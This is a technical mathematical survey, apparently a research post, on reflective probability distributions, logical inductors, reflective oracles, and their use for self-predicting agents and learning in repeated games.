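- By the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, f_V has a fixed point. The set of fixed points is closed, so there is a least one, ℙ.
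- Since step 1 finds nothing, V returns the values of ℙ. The statements about V to which ℙ gives probability 1 are therefore statements about ℙ itself.

The last point matters because a fixed point of f_V would not be enough if V defined some other function. The distribution would then assign probability 1 to the false claim that V's values match the distribution's own.

The construction needs an algorithm that lists the axioms of T, because without one the search in step 1 would not be a finite computation. T must also contain enough arithmetic to verify such computations. T need not be sound, although soundness would shorten the argument about step 1. In this version, L must be able to describe the set of all fixed points of f_V, which the language of set theory can do.

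### The version with a halting oracle

Step 1 is easy for a procedure with an oracle for the halting problem, because the oracle can determine whether the search ever succeeds. Step 2 is much harder, since the least fixed point is the least member of a set of infinite objects. The second version of V replaces step 2 with a procedure that finds some fixed point, not necessarily the least.

This procedure uses an auxiliary theory U, which contains a symbol P for an unknown fixed point. One can build U from simple axioms:

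- basic facts about rational numbers and their order;
- one axiom for each instance of the coherence conditions;
- P('φ') = 1 for each φ in T;
- for each φ, a and b, the axiom "if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < V('φ') < b') = 1".

Each axiom about P involves only finitely many of its values, and no axiom requires P to be least. If step 1 finds nothing, f_V has a fixed point by the previous argument. Interpreting P as that fixed point makes every axiom true, so U is consistent.

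The procedure then extends U to a complete theory. It goes through the sentences in the language of U and adds each one that is consistent with U and the sentences already added. The oracle decides each case, because a search for a contradiction halts exactly when there is one.

In this complete theory, P('φ') may be infinitesimally close to a real number without equaling it, so the procedure has to take standard parts. The standard part of P('φ') is the one real number that, in the theory, lies within every positive rational distance of P('φ'). Benson-Tilsen traces this technique to Fallenstein.

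Shrinking open intervals that all contain P('φ') may have no real number in common. If P('φ') is a positive infinitesimal, for example, the open intervals from 0 to 1/10, from 0 to 1/100, from 0 to 1/1000 and so on all contain it, but no real number lies in all of them because they exclude 0. The procedure therefore widens each interval slightly at both ends before returning it, so that they all contain 0, the standard part of P('φ'). Because V returns shrinking rational intervals instead of real numbers, arithmetic can express the whole definition.

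Let ℙ(φ) be the standard part of P('φ'). The coherence conditions are equations and non-strict inequalities, so taking standard parts preserves them. For reflection, suppose a < ℙ(φ) < b. Since P('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by at most an infinitesimal, it also lies in this interval, so "a < P('φ') < b" is in the complete theory. By the last group of axioms, the theory also contains P('a < V('φ') < b') = 1, so ℙ assigns probability 1 to "a < V('φ') < b".

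Without the oracle, an algorithm can revise these decisions as searches succeed. Each decision changes only finitely often, so ℙ is limit-computable.

This is close to the best possible, because the separation argument shows that no coherent distribution over such a theory is computable. As with the pruned tree, though, computing ℙ does not require the full strength of a halting oracle. A completion of U is enough, because the program can leave out step 1, whose search never succeeds. By the low basis theorem, we can define step 2 with a completion that does not solve the halting problem, and then ℙ does not solve it either.

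*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses reflective oracles for players in repeated games and for an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, and all its results are also limit-computable. But reflective oracles do not seem to make reflection for all sentences easier to achieve. Malo says that Jessica Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano showed that one cannot readily use them to define reflective probabilistic logics.

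### The price of unpredictability

Step 1 prevents T from refuting even absurd claims about V. For instance, T cannot refute "0.1 < V('0 = 0') < 0.2", although ℙ assigns it probability 0. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this weakens the main potential use of a definable reflective distribution, which was to allow concrete reasoning about the distribution within the theory.

ℙ also assigns probability 1 to a false sentence of L. Let λ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "V('λ') < 1". As before, reflection implies ℙ(λ) = 1. The earlier λ used the bare symbol P, so its truth depended on the interpretation of P. Here V defines ℙ, so V('λ') is exactly 1 and λ is false. The same argument applies to any distribution that reflects on its own definition.

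ℙ must also be certain of a more general falsehood, namely that σ is false, where σ is the sentence "V defines a coherent, reflective distribution that gives T probability 1". The argument that such a distribution gives λ probability 1 is simple enough to formalise in T, so T proves that σ implies V('λ') = 1, and hence that σ implies "not λ". Since ℙ(not λ) is 0, ℙ(σ) is 0 too. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* has a related result for a language with an added symbol.

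If T can prove the existence theorem, as ZFC can, then T proves that its own consistency implies σ. Since ℙ assigns σ probability 0, it must also assign probability 0 to "T is consistent". So ℙ assigns probability 1 both to every axiom of T and to the statement that T is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, there are models in which all of these statements hold. Such models contain a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is not an ordinary natural number.

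In these models the search in step 1 succeeds, and V takes its values from a table. The table counts as finite inside the model, but it has an entry for every actual sentence with positive probability. These entries agree with ℙ up to infinitesimals. So ℙ describes the values of V correctly but assigns probability 1 to the false claim that they come from step 1, when they actually come from step 2.

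A commenter under the post was not worried that T proves so little about V, reasoning that we can condition on explicit observations about the distribution as long as it does not dogmatically believe falsehoods about itself. This works for individual reflection statements, which already have probability 1. But the examples λ and σ show that ℙ does hold dogmatic false beliefs, and conditioning on a sentence with probability 0 is undefined. The commenter also thought the important next step was to find a distribution that gives its own reflection principle positive probability, which would require a weaker principle.

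The metalanguage objection still partly applies, because L can now define ℙ but T cannot prove that the definition works. A coherent distribution that gives T probability 1 exists only if T is consistent, so any theory that proves V defines one also proves that T is consistent. Benson-Tilsen thinks Peano arithmetic can probably prove the converse, that V defines such a distribution if T is consistent, but did not find the required form of Kakutani's theorem in the literature on weak theories. The earlier proof that treats finitely many sentences at a time may avoid this problem, because it needs only the finite-dimensional theorem and compactness.

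### Questions from 2015

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* ends with a list of open questions, some of them Christiano's. Several now have at least partial answers:

- Can an algorithm approximate a reflective distribution from below? No, as shown earlier.
- Can a weaker kind of reflection be computable? Yes, as logical inductors showed in 2016.
- Can a distribution be reflective in a weaker sense and also give its own reflectivity a high probability? Yes, if reflection concerns expectations and the language has a symbol for them. The conjecture that a formula could replace this symbol seems to be still open.
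- Can T prove useful facts about a reflective distribution that it can define? It can prove a few if we write them into the definition. For example, we can make V return 1 at "0 = 0" in every case and have step 1 ignore behaviours that disagree. The image sets stay non-empty, because every coherent distribution gives "0 = 0" probability 1. But T cannot prove σ, so there is a limit to how far this can go.

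Two broader questions are which reflective properties an agent needs to verify its own reasoning when it makes decisions, and which bad beliefs coherence and reflection rule out. Both remain open, though these two conditions are known to allow certainty that T is inconsistent.

### Logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues obtained an algorithm by giving up coherence at any finite time. A logical inductor is a sequence of belief states ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, …, one for each day. In their construction, each belief state is a finite table that assigns rational numbers to sentences, and every sentence outside the table gets 0. Meanwhile, a separate process lists the theorems of T.

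"Logical Induction" treats ℙₙ(φ) as the price on day n of a share that pays 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. A trader has a strategy for each day, which sets the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded but its possible profits do not, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems listed so far. The sequence of ℙₙ is a logical inductor if it cannot be exploited by any trader whose strategy for day n an algorithm can write out in time polynomial in n.

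To set the prices for day n, the algorithm combines suitably chosen traders into a single one, with limits on how much each can lose. On any day this combined trader deals in finitely many sentences. For a table v of prices, let t(v, φ) be the number of shares of φ that it buys, with a negative number for sales. The map

v(φ) → v(φ) + t(v, φ), cut off at 0 and 1,

is a continuous function from a finite-dimensional cube to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At the fixed point, the trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, and it cannot profit from either. If it buys 0.6 − v shares of a single sentence at price v, the fixed point is 0.6, where it does not trade. If it always buys two shares, the fixed point is 1.

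The fixed-point argument relies on the continuity requirement here, just as it relies on convex image sets for f. Without it, a trader could buy one share if the price is below 0.3 and sell one otherwise. The map would then send every price below 0.3 to 1 and all other prices to 0, so it would have no fixed point. Exact reflection causes the same problem for the sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3".

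The algorithm needs only an approximate fixed point. On day n, it tries tables of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ, whatever the sentences' truth values. It can check each table because finitely many sentences have only finitely many possible truth assignments. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1 in total.

The coherent distribution to which the prices converge, ℙ_∞, is limit-computable.

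### Introspection and what it weakens

An algorithm computes the prices, so a sentence about ℙₙ(φ) is a sentence about the output of a program and doesn't require a symbol P. T can prove the exact value of every price.

The introspection theorem applies to sequences of sentences and bounds. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that an algorithm can write out in polynomial time. Let aₙ and bₙ be probabilities that may depend continuously on the prices up to day n, through a rule that can also be written out in polynomial time. Then for every sequence of positive rationals δₙ that an algorithm can write out in polynomial time and that converges to 0, there is a sequence of positive rationals εₙ converging to 0 such that, for every n:

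1. if aₙ + δₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then ℙₙ("aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
2. if ℙₙ(φₙ) is not strictly between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then ℙₙ("aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

A reflective distribution gives its reflection statements probability exactly 1, while a logical inductor only gives them probability within εₙ of 1, and only if the value is at least δₙ inside the interval. Both εₙ and δₙ shrink over time, but the theorem does not give a computable bound on εₙ or guarantee anything about a particular day. For example, the sequence is still a logical inductor if we replace all the prices on day 23 with 0.

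The self-knowledge must be approximate because T proves the exact values of ℙₙ. If ℙₙ were coherent and gave T probability 1, it would also give probability 1 to the statements of those values, which would lead to the same contradiction as exact reflection.

For example, fix a rational p strictly between 0 and 1, and let T prove χₙ equivalent to "ℙₙ('χₙ') < p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price ℙₙ(χₙ) converges to p. If the price on day n were clearly below p, χₙ would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above p, χₙ would be false and they would sell. With p = 0.8, the price gets so close to 0.8 that it looks, to any efficient trader, 80% likely to be just below 0.8 and 20% likely to be at or just above it. For a reflective distribution, the corresponding differences from p are infinitesimal. Here the differences are ordinary numbers that shrink to 0, and T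 decides each χₙ once the price is known.

Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs in a qualified way. Roughly, conditional on φₙ having a probability above p on some later day, its probability today is at least about p. A sharp cut-off would make this false. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to the claim that its own later probability is below 0.5. If that probability is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false. The theorem therefore replaces the cut-off with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p.

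Introspection relates the beliefs on day n to the prices on day n, and it does not extend to the limit. Suppose T is sound, and let Λ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "the limit of the prices of Λ is below 1". If ℙ_∞ were reflective about its own definition, it would give Λ probability 1, for the same reason as with λ. But ℙ_∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems of T, so T would prove Λ. Then Λ would be true, so its limiting price would be below 1, contradicting its probability of 1.

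The same property also prevents ℙ_∞ from assigning probability 1 to "T is inconsistent". If T is sound, it proves neither its own consistency nor its inconsistency, so ℙ_∞ assigns "T is consistent" a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

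## Other results obtained by changing the map

A distribution that reflects on its own definition gives probability 0 to the sentence stating that it does. One might try to fix this by changing the map to return only the members of f(ℙ) that give this sentence probability 1. The image sets would remain convex and the graph would remain closed, because mixtures and limits preserve probability 1, but some image sets could be empty.

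### Certainty about coherence but not about reflection

We return to the language L' with its symbol P, and assume that an algorithm lists the axioms of T. Let coh be the sentence "P is coherent and gives every sentence of T probability 1". Let refl be the sentence "for all φ, a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1".

If T has a standard model of set theory that contains every member of A, we can require the outputs of the map to give coh probability 1. We interpret P in this model as ℙ itself, as in Fallenstein's argument about comprehension, because the finite tables are 0 at all but finitely many sentences and so are not coherent. The reflection statements of ℙ are then true in the model, and so is coh, because every member of A is coherent. The image sets are therefore non-empty, and the fixed-point theorem gives a reflective distribution that assigns probability 1 to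 its own coherence.

The same argument fails for refl, which is false of most members of A. Suppose ℙ is not reflective. Then for some φ, a and b, ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b, but ℙ assigns the sentence ρ, "a < P('φ') < b", a probability below some rational c < 1. Any ℚ that describes ℙ correctly assigns probability 1 to both ρ and "P('ρ') < c". Together these two sentences contradict refl, so ℚ(refl) = 0. Requiring only a small positive probability for refl would therefore not help.

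If ℙ is reflective, its image under the changed map is not empty. The point mass on the standard model with P interpreted as ℙ gives both coh and refl probability 1. But this point mass is not itself reflective, and no reflective distribution can do the same. In fact, every reflective ℙ in A gives "coh and refl" probability 0. The proof follows the earlier one about σ but spells out the steps inside T, with λ again equivalent to "P('λ') < 1":

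1. Since ℙ is reflective, ℙ(λ) = 1, as shown earlier.
2. Now reason inside T. Assume coh and refl, and suppose P('λ') < 1. By coh, P('λ') is not negative, so −1 < P('λ') < 1. By refl, P('−1 < P('λ') < 1') = 1.
3. T proves that the quoted sentence implies λ, so by coh, P('λ') = 1. This contradicts the supposition. Hence coh and refl together imply P('λ') = 1.
4. So T proves that coh and refl together imply "not λ", and ℙ(coh and refl) is at most ℙ(not λ), which is 0.

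A reflective distribution that is certain of coh, the statement that P is coherent, must therefore give probability 0 to refl, the statement that P is reflective.

This result ruled out a plan to strengthen reflection. The plan was to find a distribution that gives its own reflection principle positive probability, then condition on that principle repeatedly.

Allowing a fixed error ε > 0 helps with single sentences. For any φ, a and b, a reflective ℙ gives probability 1 to

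"if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε".

If ℙ(φ) is in [a, b], it lies strictly inside the wider interval. The inner statement then has probability 1 by reflection. Applying reflection again gives probability 1 to the claim that P assigns the inner statement a value above 1 − ε. If ℙ(φ) is outside [a, b], "a < P('φ') < b" has probability 0.

By countable additivity, ℙ assigns probability 1 to all these instances holding together. But the general statement "for all φ, a and b" is stronger, because in a non-standard model it also covers "sentences" whose numbers are not ordinary numbers. In a public discussion of the impossibility proof, one participant thought that Christiano could rule out the general statement for small ε, but did not remember the details. Another asked whether ε could vary with φ.

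### Expectations instead of probabilities

A distribution can be certain that it is reflective if reflection is defined in terms of expectations. A bounded quantity X is a formula for which T proves that it defines exactly one real number and that this number lies in a specific bounded interval. For example, X could equal 1 if a sentence θ is true and 0 otherwise. The expectation of this X is the probability of θ, so expectations and coherent distributions contain the same information.

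Let 𝔼[X] be the actual expectation of X, and let E be a symbol in the language that takes the place of P. An expectation is reflective if

𝔼[E('X')] = 𝔼[X]

for every bounded quantity X. This condition is weaker than the 2013 one because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. For instance, let G be equivalent to "E('G') < 0.3", where E('G') is short for the expectation of the quantity that is 1 if G is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose E('G') is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Then G has probability 1/2, and the average of E('G') is also 1/2, so the equation holds for G. A reflective distribution would have to give G probability 0.3.

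The new map sends 𝔼 to the set of all expectations 𝔽 with 𝔽[E('X')] = 𝔼[X] for every bounded X. The image sets are convex and the graph is closed, because mixtures and limits preserve these equations. To show that the image sets are non-empty, we start from a theory that is true of the universe of sets, such as ZFC, and interpret E as 𝔼. The fixed points are the reflective expectations. Unlike reflective distributions, they form a convex set, because each condition 𝔼[E('X')] = 𝔼[X] is linear in 𝔼.

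Let refl be the sentence "E('E('X')') = E('X') for every bounded X". We still cannot require every output to give refl probability 1, because then only a reflective 𝔼 could have any outputs. If 𝔽 is in the image of 𝔼 and gives refl probability 1, then 𝔽 gives E('E('X')') and E('X') the same expectation. By the definition of the map, these expectations are 𝔼[E('X')] and 𝔼[X], so 𝔼 is reflective.

The solution is to require more confidence as the input gets closer to being reflective. We number the bounded quantities X₁, X₂, X₃, … and define the distance between two expectations as the sum of the terms

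|𝔼[Xₖ] − ℍ[Xₖ]| / (2ᵏ × the length of the interval for Xₖ),

leaving out quantities whose interval is a single point. Let d be the distance from 𝔼 to the nearest reflective expectation, which exists by compactness. The changed map keeps only those 𝔽 that give refl a probability of at least 1 − d.

To find such an 𝔽 when d > 0, let ℍ be a reflective expectation at distance d from 𝔼, and define

𝕁 = ℍ + (𝔼 − ℍ)/d.

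Then (1 − d)ℍ + d𝕁 = 𝔼. We take one model in which E is ℍ and another in which E is 𝕁, and mix their point masses with weights 1 − d and d. The mixture gives each E('X') the expectation 𝔼[X]. It also gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d, because refl is true in the first model.

The values of 𝕁 can be extreme. Suppose X₁ lies between 0 and 1, ℍ[X₁] = 0.5, 𝔼[X₁] = 0.6 and d = 0.05. Then 𝕁[X₁] is 2.5, which is impossible as an average of X₁, although 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 is 0.6, as required. The axioms about E must therefore permit such values. They state that E is linear, and that E('Xₖ') lies in the interval for Xₖ after we extend it at both ends by 2ᵏ times its length. For X₁ this permits everything from −2 to 3. The definition of d guarantees that 𝕁 always stays within these wider bounds. (We add the axioms in stages, because each stage makes new quantities such as E('X₁') bounded.)

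The graph is still closed because d varies continuously with 𝔼 and "at least 1 − d" is a non-strict inequality. At a fixed point, 𝔼 is reflective, so d = 0 and 𝔼 assigns probability 1 to refl. The same method makes 𝔼 assign probability 1 to any other sentence true of all reflective expectations, for instance that E respects the original bounds.

The proof about λ does not work for E. Its second step went from P('λ') being below 1 to certainty that it is below 1. If E('λ') is 0.9, reflection implies only that E('λ') averages 0.9, so it may sometimes be 1. The existence proof first appeared online with a warning that nobody had yet vetted it.

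### An oracle for questions about machines

*Reflective Oracles* keeps exact probabilities but replaces sentences with programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a rational number p. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer 1 when M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 when this probability is below p. When the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. Answers to different calls are independent, even for the same query.

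Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If M output 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would answer 1 and M would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would answer 0 and M would always output 1. So M must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. Similarly, a reflective distribution gives probability 0.3 to "P('G') < 0.3" and 0.7 to "P('G') ≥ 0.3".

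To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use two families of numbers between 0 and 1. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query, and eval(M) represents the probability that M outputs 1. The map sends (query, eval) to all pairs (query', eval') that follow these rules:

- query'(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If they are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
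- If M halts at once with output 0 or 1, eval'(M) is that output.
- If M's first step leads to a new state N, eval'(M) = eval(N), where we count N as a program in its own right.
- If the first step is a coin toss that leads to N with probability r and to N' otherwise, eval'(M) = r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N').
- If the first step is an oracle call, the same formula applies, with the query value for that call as r and N as the state after the answer 1.

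If M halts at once with any other output, eval'(M) can be any number from 0 to 1.

At a fixed point, induction on n shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within n steps. If M always halts with 0 or 1, then as n grows both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1, so eval(M) equals that probability. If M may run forever, eval(M) lies somewhere between the two bounds.

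The table compares this proof with the 2013 one.

| | Reflective distributions | Reflective oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Points of the space | coherent distributions that give T probability 1 | all pairs (query, eval) |
| Why image sets are non-empty | finite tables and the compactness theorem | we can choose each number separately |
| Why they are convex | mixtures keep probability 1 | each number is either fixed or free in [0,1] |
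| Why the graph is closed | a strict inequality also holds at nearby points | the same, and the formulas for eval' are continuous |
| What prevents paradox | infinitesimal differences | random answers at the threshold |

The oracle needs no infinitesimals because programs can use it only to compare probabilities, not to obtain their exact values. The counterpart of λ is a program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 1 and outputs the opposite of the answer. This program must output 1 with certainty, and the oracle must always answer 0. That answer means that the probability is at most 1, which is true, whereas a reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to λ even though λ's statement about its own probability is false. However, the oracle covers only the outputs of programs, not arbitrary sentences of L'.

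We can also fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance by making query' constant there, and the other queries still have reflective answers. In this way, every Nash equilibrium of a finite game comes from some reflective oracle, if each player asks the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. Conversely, the equilibria of a suitable game give reflective answers to n queries, provided each program makes at most B calls and asks about only those n queries. The game has n(2B + 1) players because each query needs one player, B more to imitate independent answers, and another B to keep the imitators accurate. Any algorithm for finding equilibria can therefore find such answers.

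### Conditional probabilities and actions never taken

Changing the map can also deal with the earlier problem of an agent that declines a good gamble because its reflective distribution assigns probability 0 to gambling.

This result concerns finitely many programs and an oracle that compares the chance of success given one action with the chance given another. Each point of the space is now a probability distribution D over all possible lists of oracle answers. The first version of the map sends D to the distributions whose answers are correct about D. If an action has probability 0 under D, any answer to a comparison involving it counts as correct, so the bad solutions remain.

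To exclude them, we keep only the input-output pairs whose input gives every list of answers a positive probability. We then add all limits of these pairs, which closes the graph, and all mixtures of outputs with the same input, which makes the image sets convex. The graph stays closed after we add the mixtures because Carathéodory's theorem limits how many outputs each mixture needs. The image sets are non-empty because any D is a limit of inputs that give every list positive probability, and some sequence of their outputs converges by compactness. Kakutani's original theorem is enough because there are finitely many lists of answers.

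Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 10. Whenever the input gives both actions a positive probability, the agent compares them correctly and takes 10. Limits and mixtures preserve this, so the agent takes 10 at every fixed point.

The method is less reliable with three actions. Suppose a first agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and handing over to a second agent, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In one solution, the first agent always hands over and the second always takes 1/2, because in the nearby distributions the first agent is more likely to choose 0 when the second chooses 1. This threat has probability 0 in the limit but still determines the second agent's choice.

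### Learning to play unknown games

Reflective oracles also solve a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play almost a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. If the players consider all computable strategies, for instance, their best responses may not be computable.

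In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use the class of all strategies that programs can compute with one shared reflective oracle. If a program might not halt, its eval value determines how to distribute the missing probability. Every program therefore defines a strategy, so a list of programs is also a list of strategies. The class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a strategy ζ that, for each strategy in the class, gives every history of actions at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. A player can therefore use ζ as a belief about an unknown opponent.

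The best response to such beliefs is also in the class. To choose between two actions, the player asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(v₁ − v₂ + 1), where v₁ and v₂ are the expected values of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold 1/2, the oracle's answer indicates the better action and may be random if they are equally good. A player who only approximated the two values could never confirm an exact tie.

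The existence proof needs a small change when there are more than two possible actions. For each program, eval now returns a probability for every action, and these probabilities sum to 1, so together they are a point in a simplex. The rules for eval' only copy or mix points of this simplex, so the image sets remain non-empty.

The main results cover two cases:

- In a known, computable, infinitely repeated game in which every player sees all actions, players who use ζ as their belief about each opponent and respond optimally eventually play almost like an approximate Nash equilibrium, with probability 1.
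- In an unknown computable game, the players need not even know that other players exist. They use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a possible environment at random according to their current beliefs, acting optimally for it for a while, and then drawing again. For every ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

The second result also assumes that the environments' initial probabilities add up to 1 and that the players can compute these probabilities with the oracle. The players must also be able to compute how much weight remains on future rewards. Players who only maximise expected reward under their beliefs may explore too little for this result to hold. The strategies can be limit-computable.

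John Nachbar's earlier impossibility theorems do not apply, because they assume that for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always chooses an action the randomised strategy makes reasonably likely. The oracle class violates this assumption because one of its members queries the oracle at step t about what the tth program will do and then does the opposite. No deterministic strategy in the class always chooses an action to which this member gives positive probability.

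The assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle seems the hardest to defend. There are many reflective oracles, since nothing determines the eval value of a program that merely runs forever. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for players in general, but consider it more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

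### Predictors inside their own hypothesis class

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, so agents that use reflective oracles need not reach a Nash equilibrium. For example, two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

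The most recent extension is Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which covers a single predictor of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Its hypotheses are all the probability distributions that programs can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. The predictor, ξ, is one of these hypotheses. For each hypothesis, there is a positive constant such that ξ gives every finite sequence at least that fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it.

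Because ξ belongs to the class, so does any hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts. This helps ξ learn rules that describe only part of a sequence, such as the rule that every second bit repeats the one before. In classical Solomonoff induction, which has no such oracle, the standard predictor can fail to learn this rule if someone uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the other bits.

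Suppose a rule specifies, at each step, an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1. Kusum compares ξ with the hypothesis that uses ξ's forecast when it lies in the interval and the nearest endpoint otherwise. This hypothesis is in the class, so it can outperform ξ only by a bounded amount. It follows that the squared distances between ξ's forecasts and the intervals have an expected sum of at most

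½(K + C) ln 2,

whatever process generates the sequence, as long as it obeys the rule. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the intervals, and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, for example, ξ would miss the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,466 times on average.

A similar comparison shows that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if its forecasts keep falling between 0.6 and 0.7, the long-run proportion of 1s at those steps also lies in that range, with suitable weighting for forecasts near the endpoints. Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class, but leaves open whether ξ has this property.
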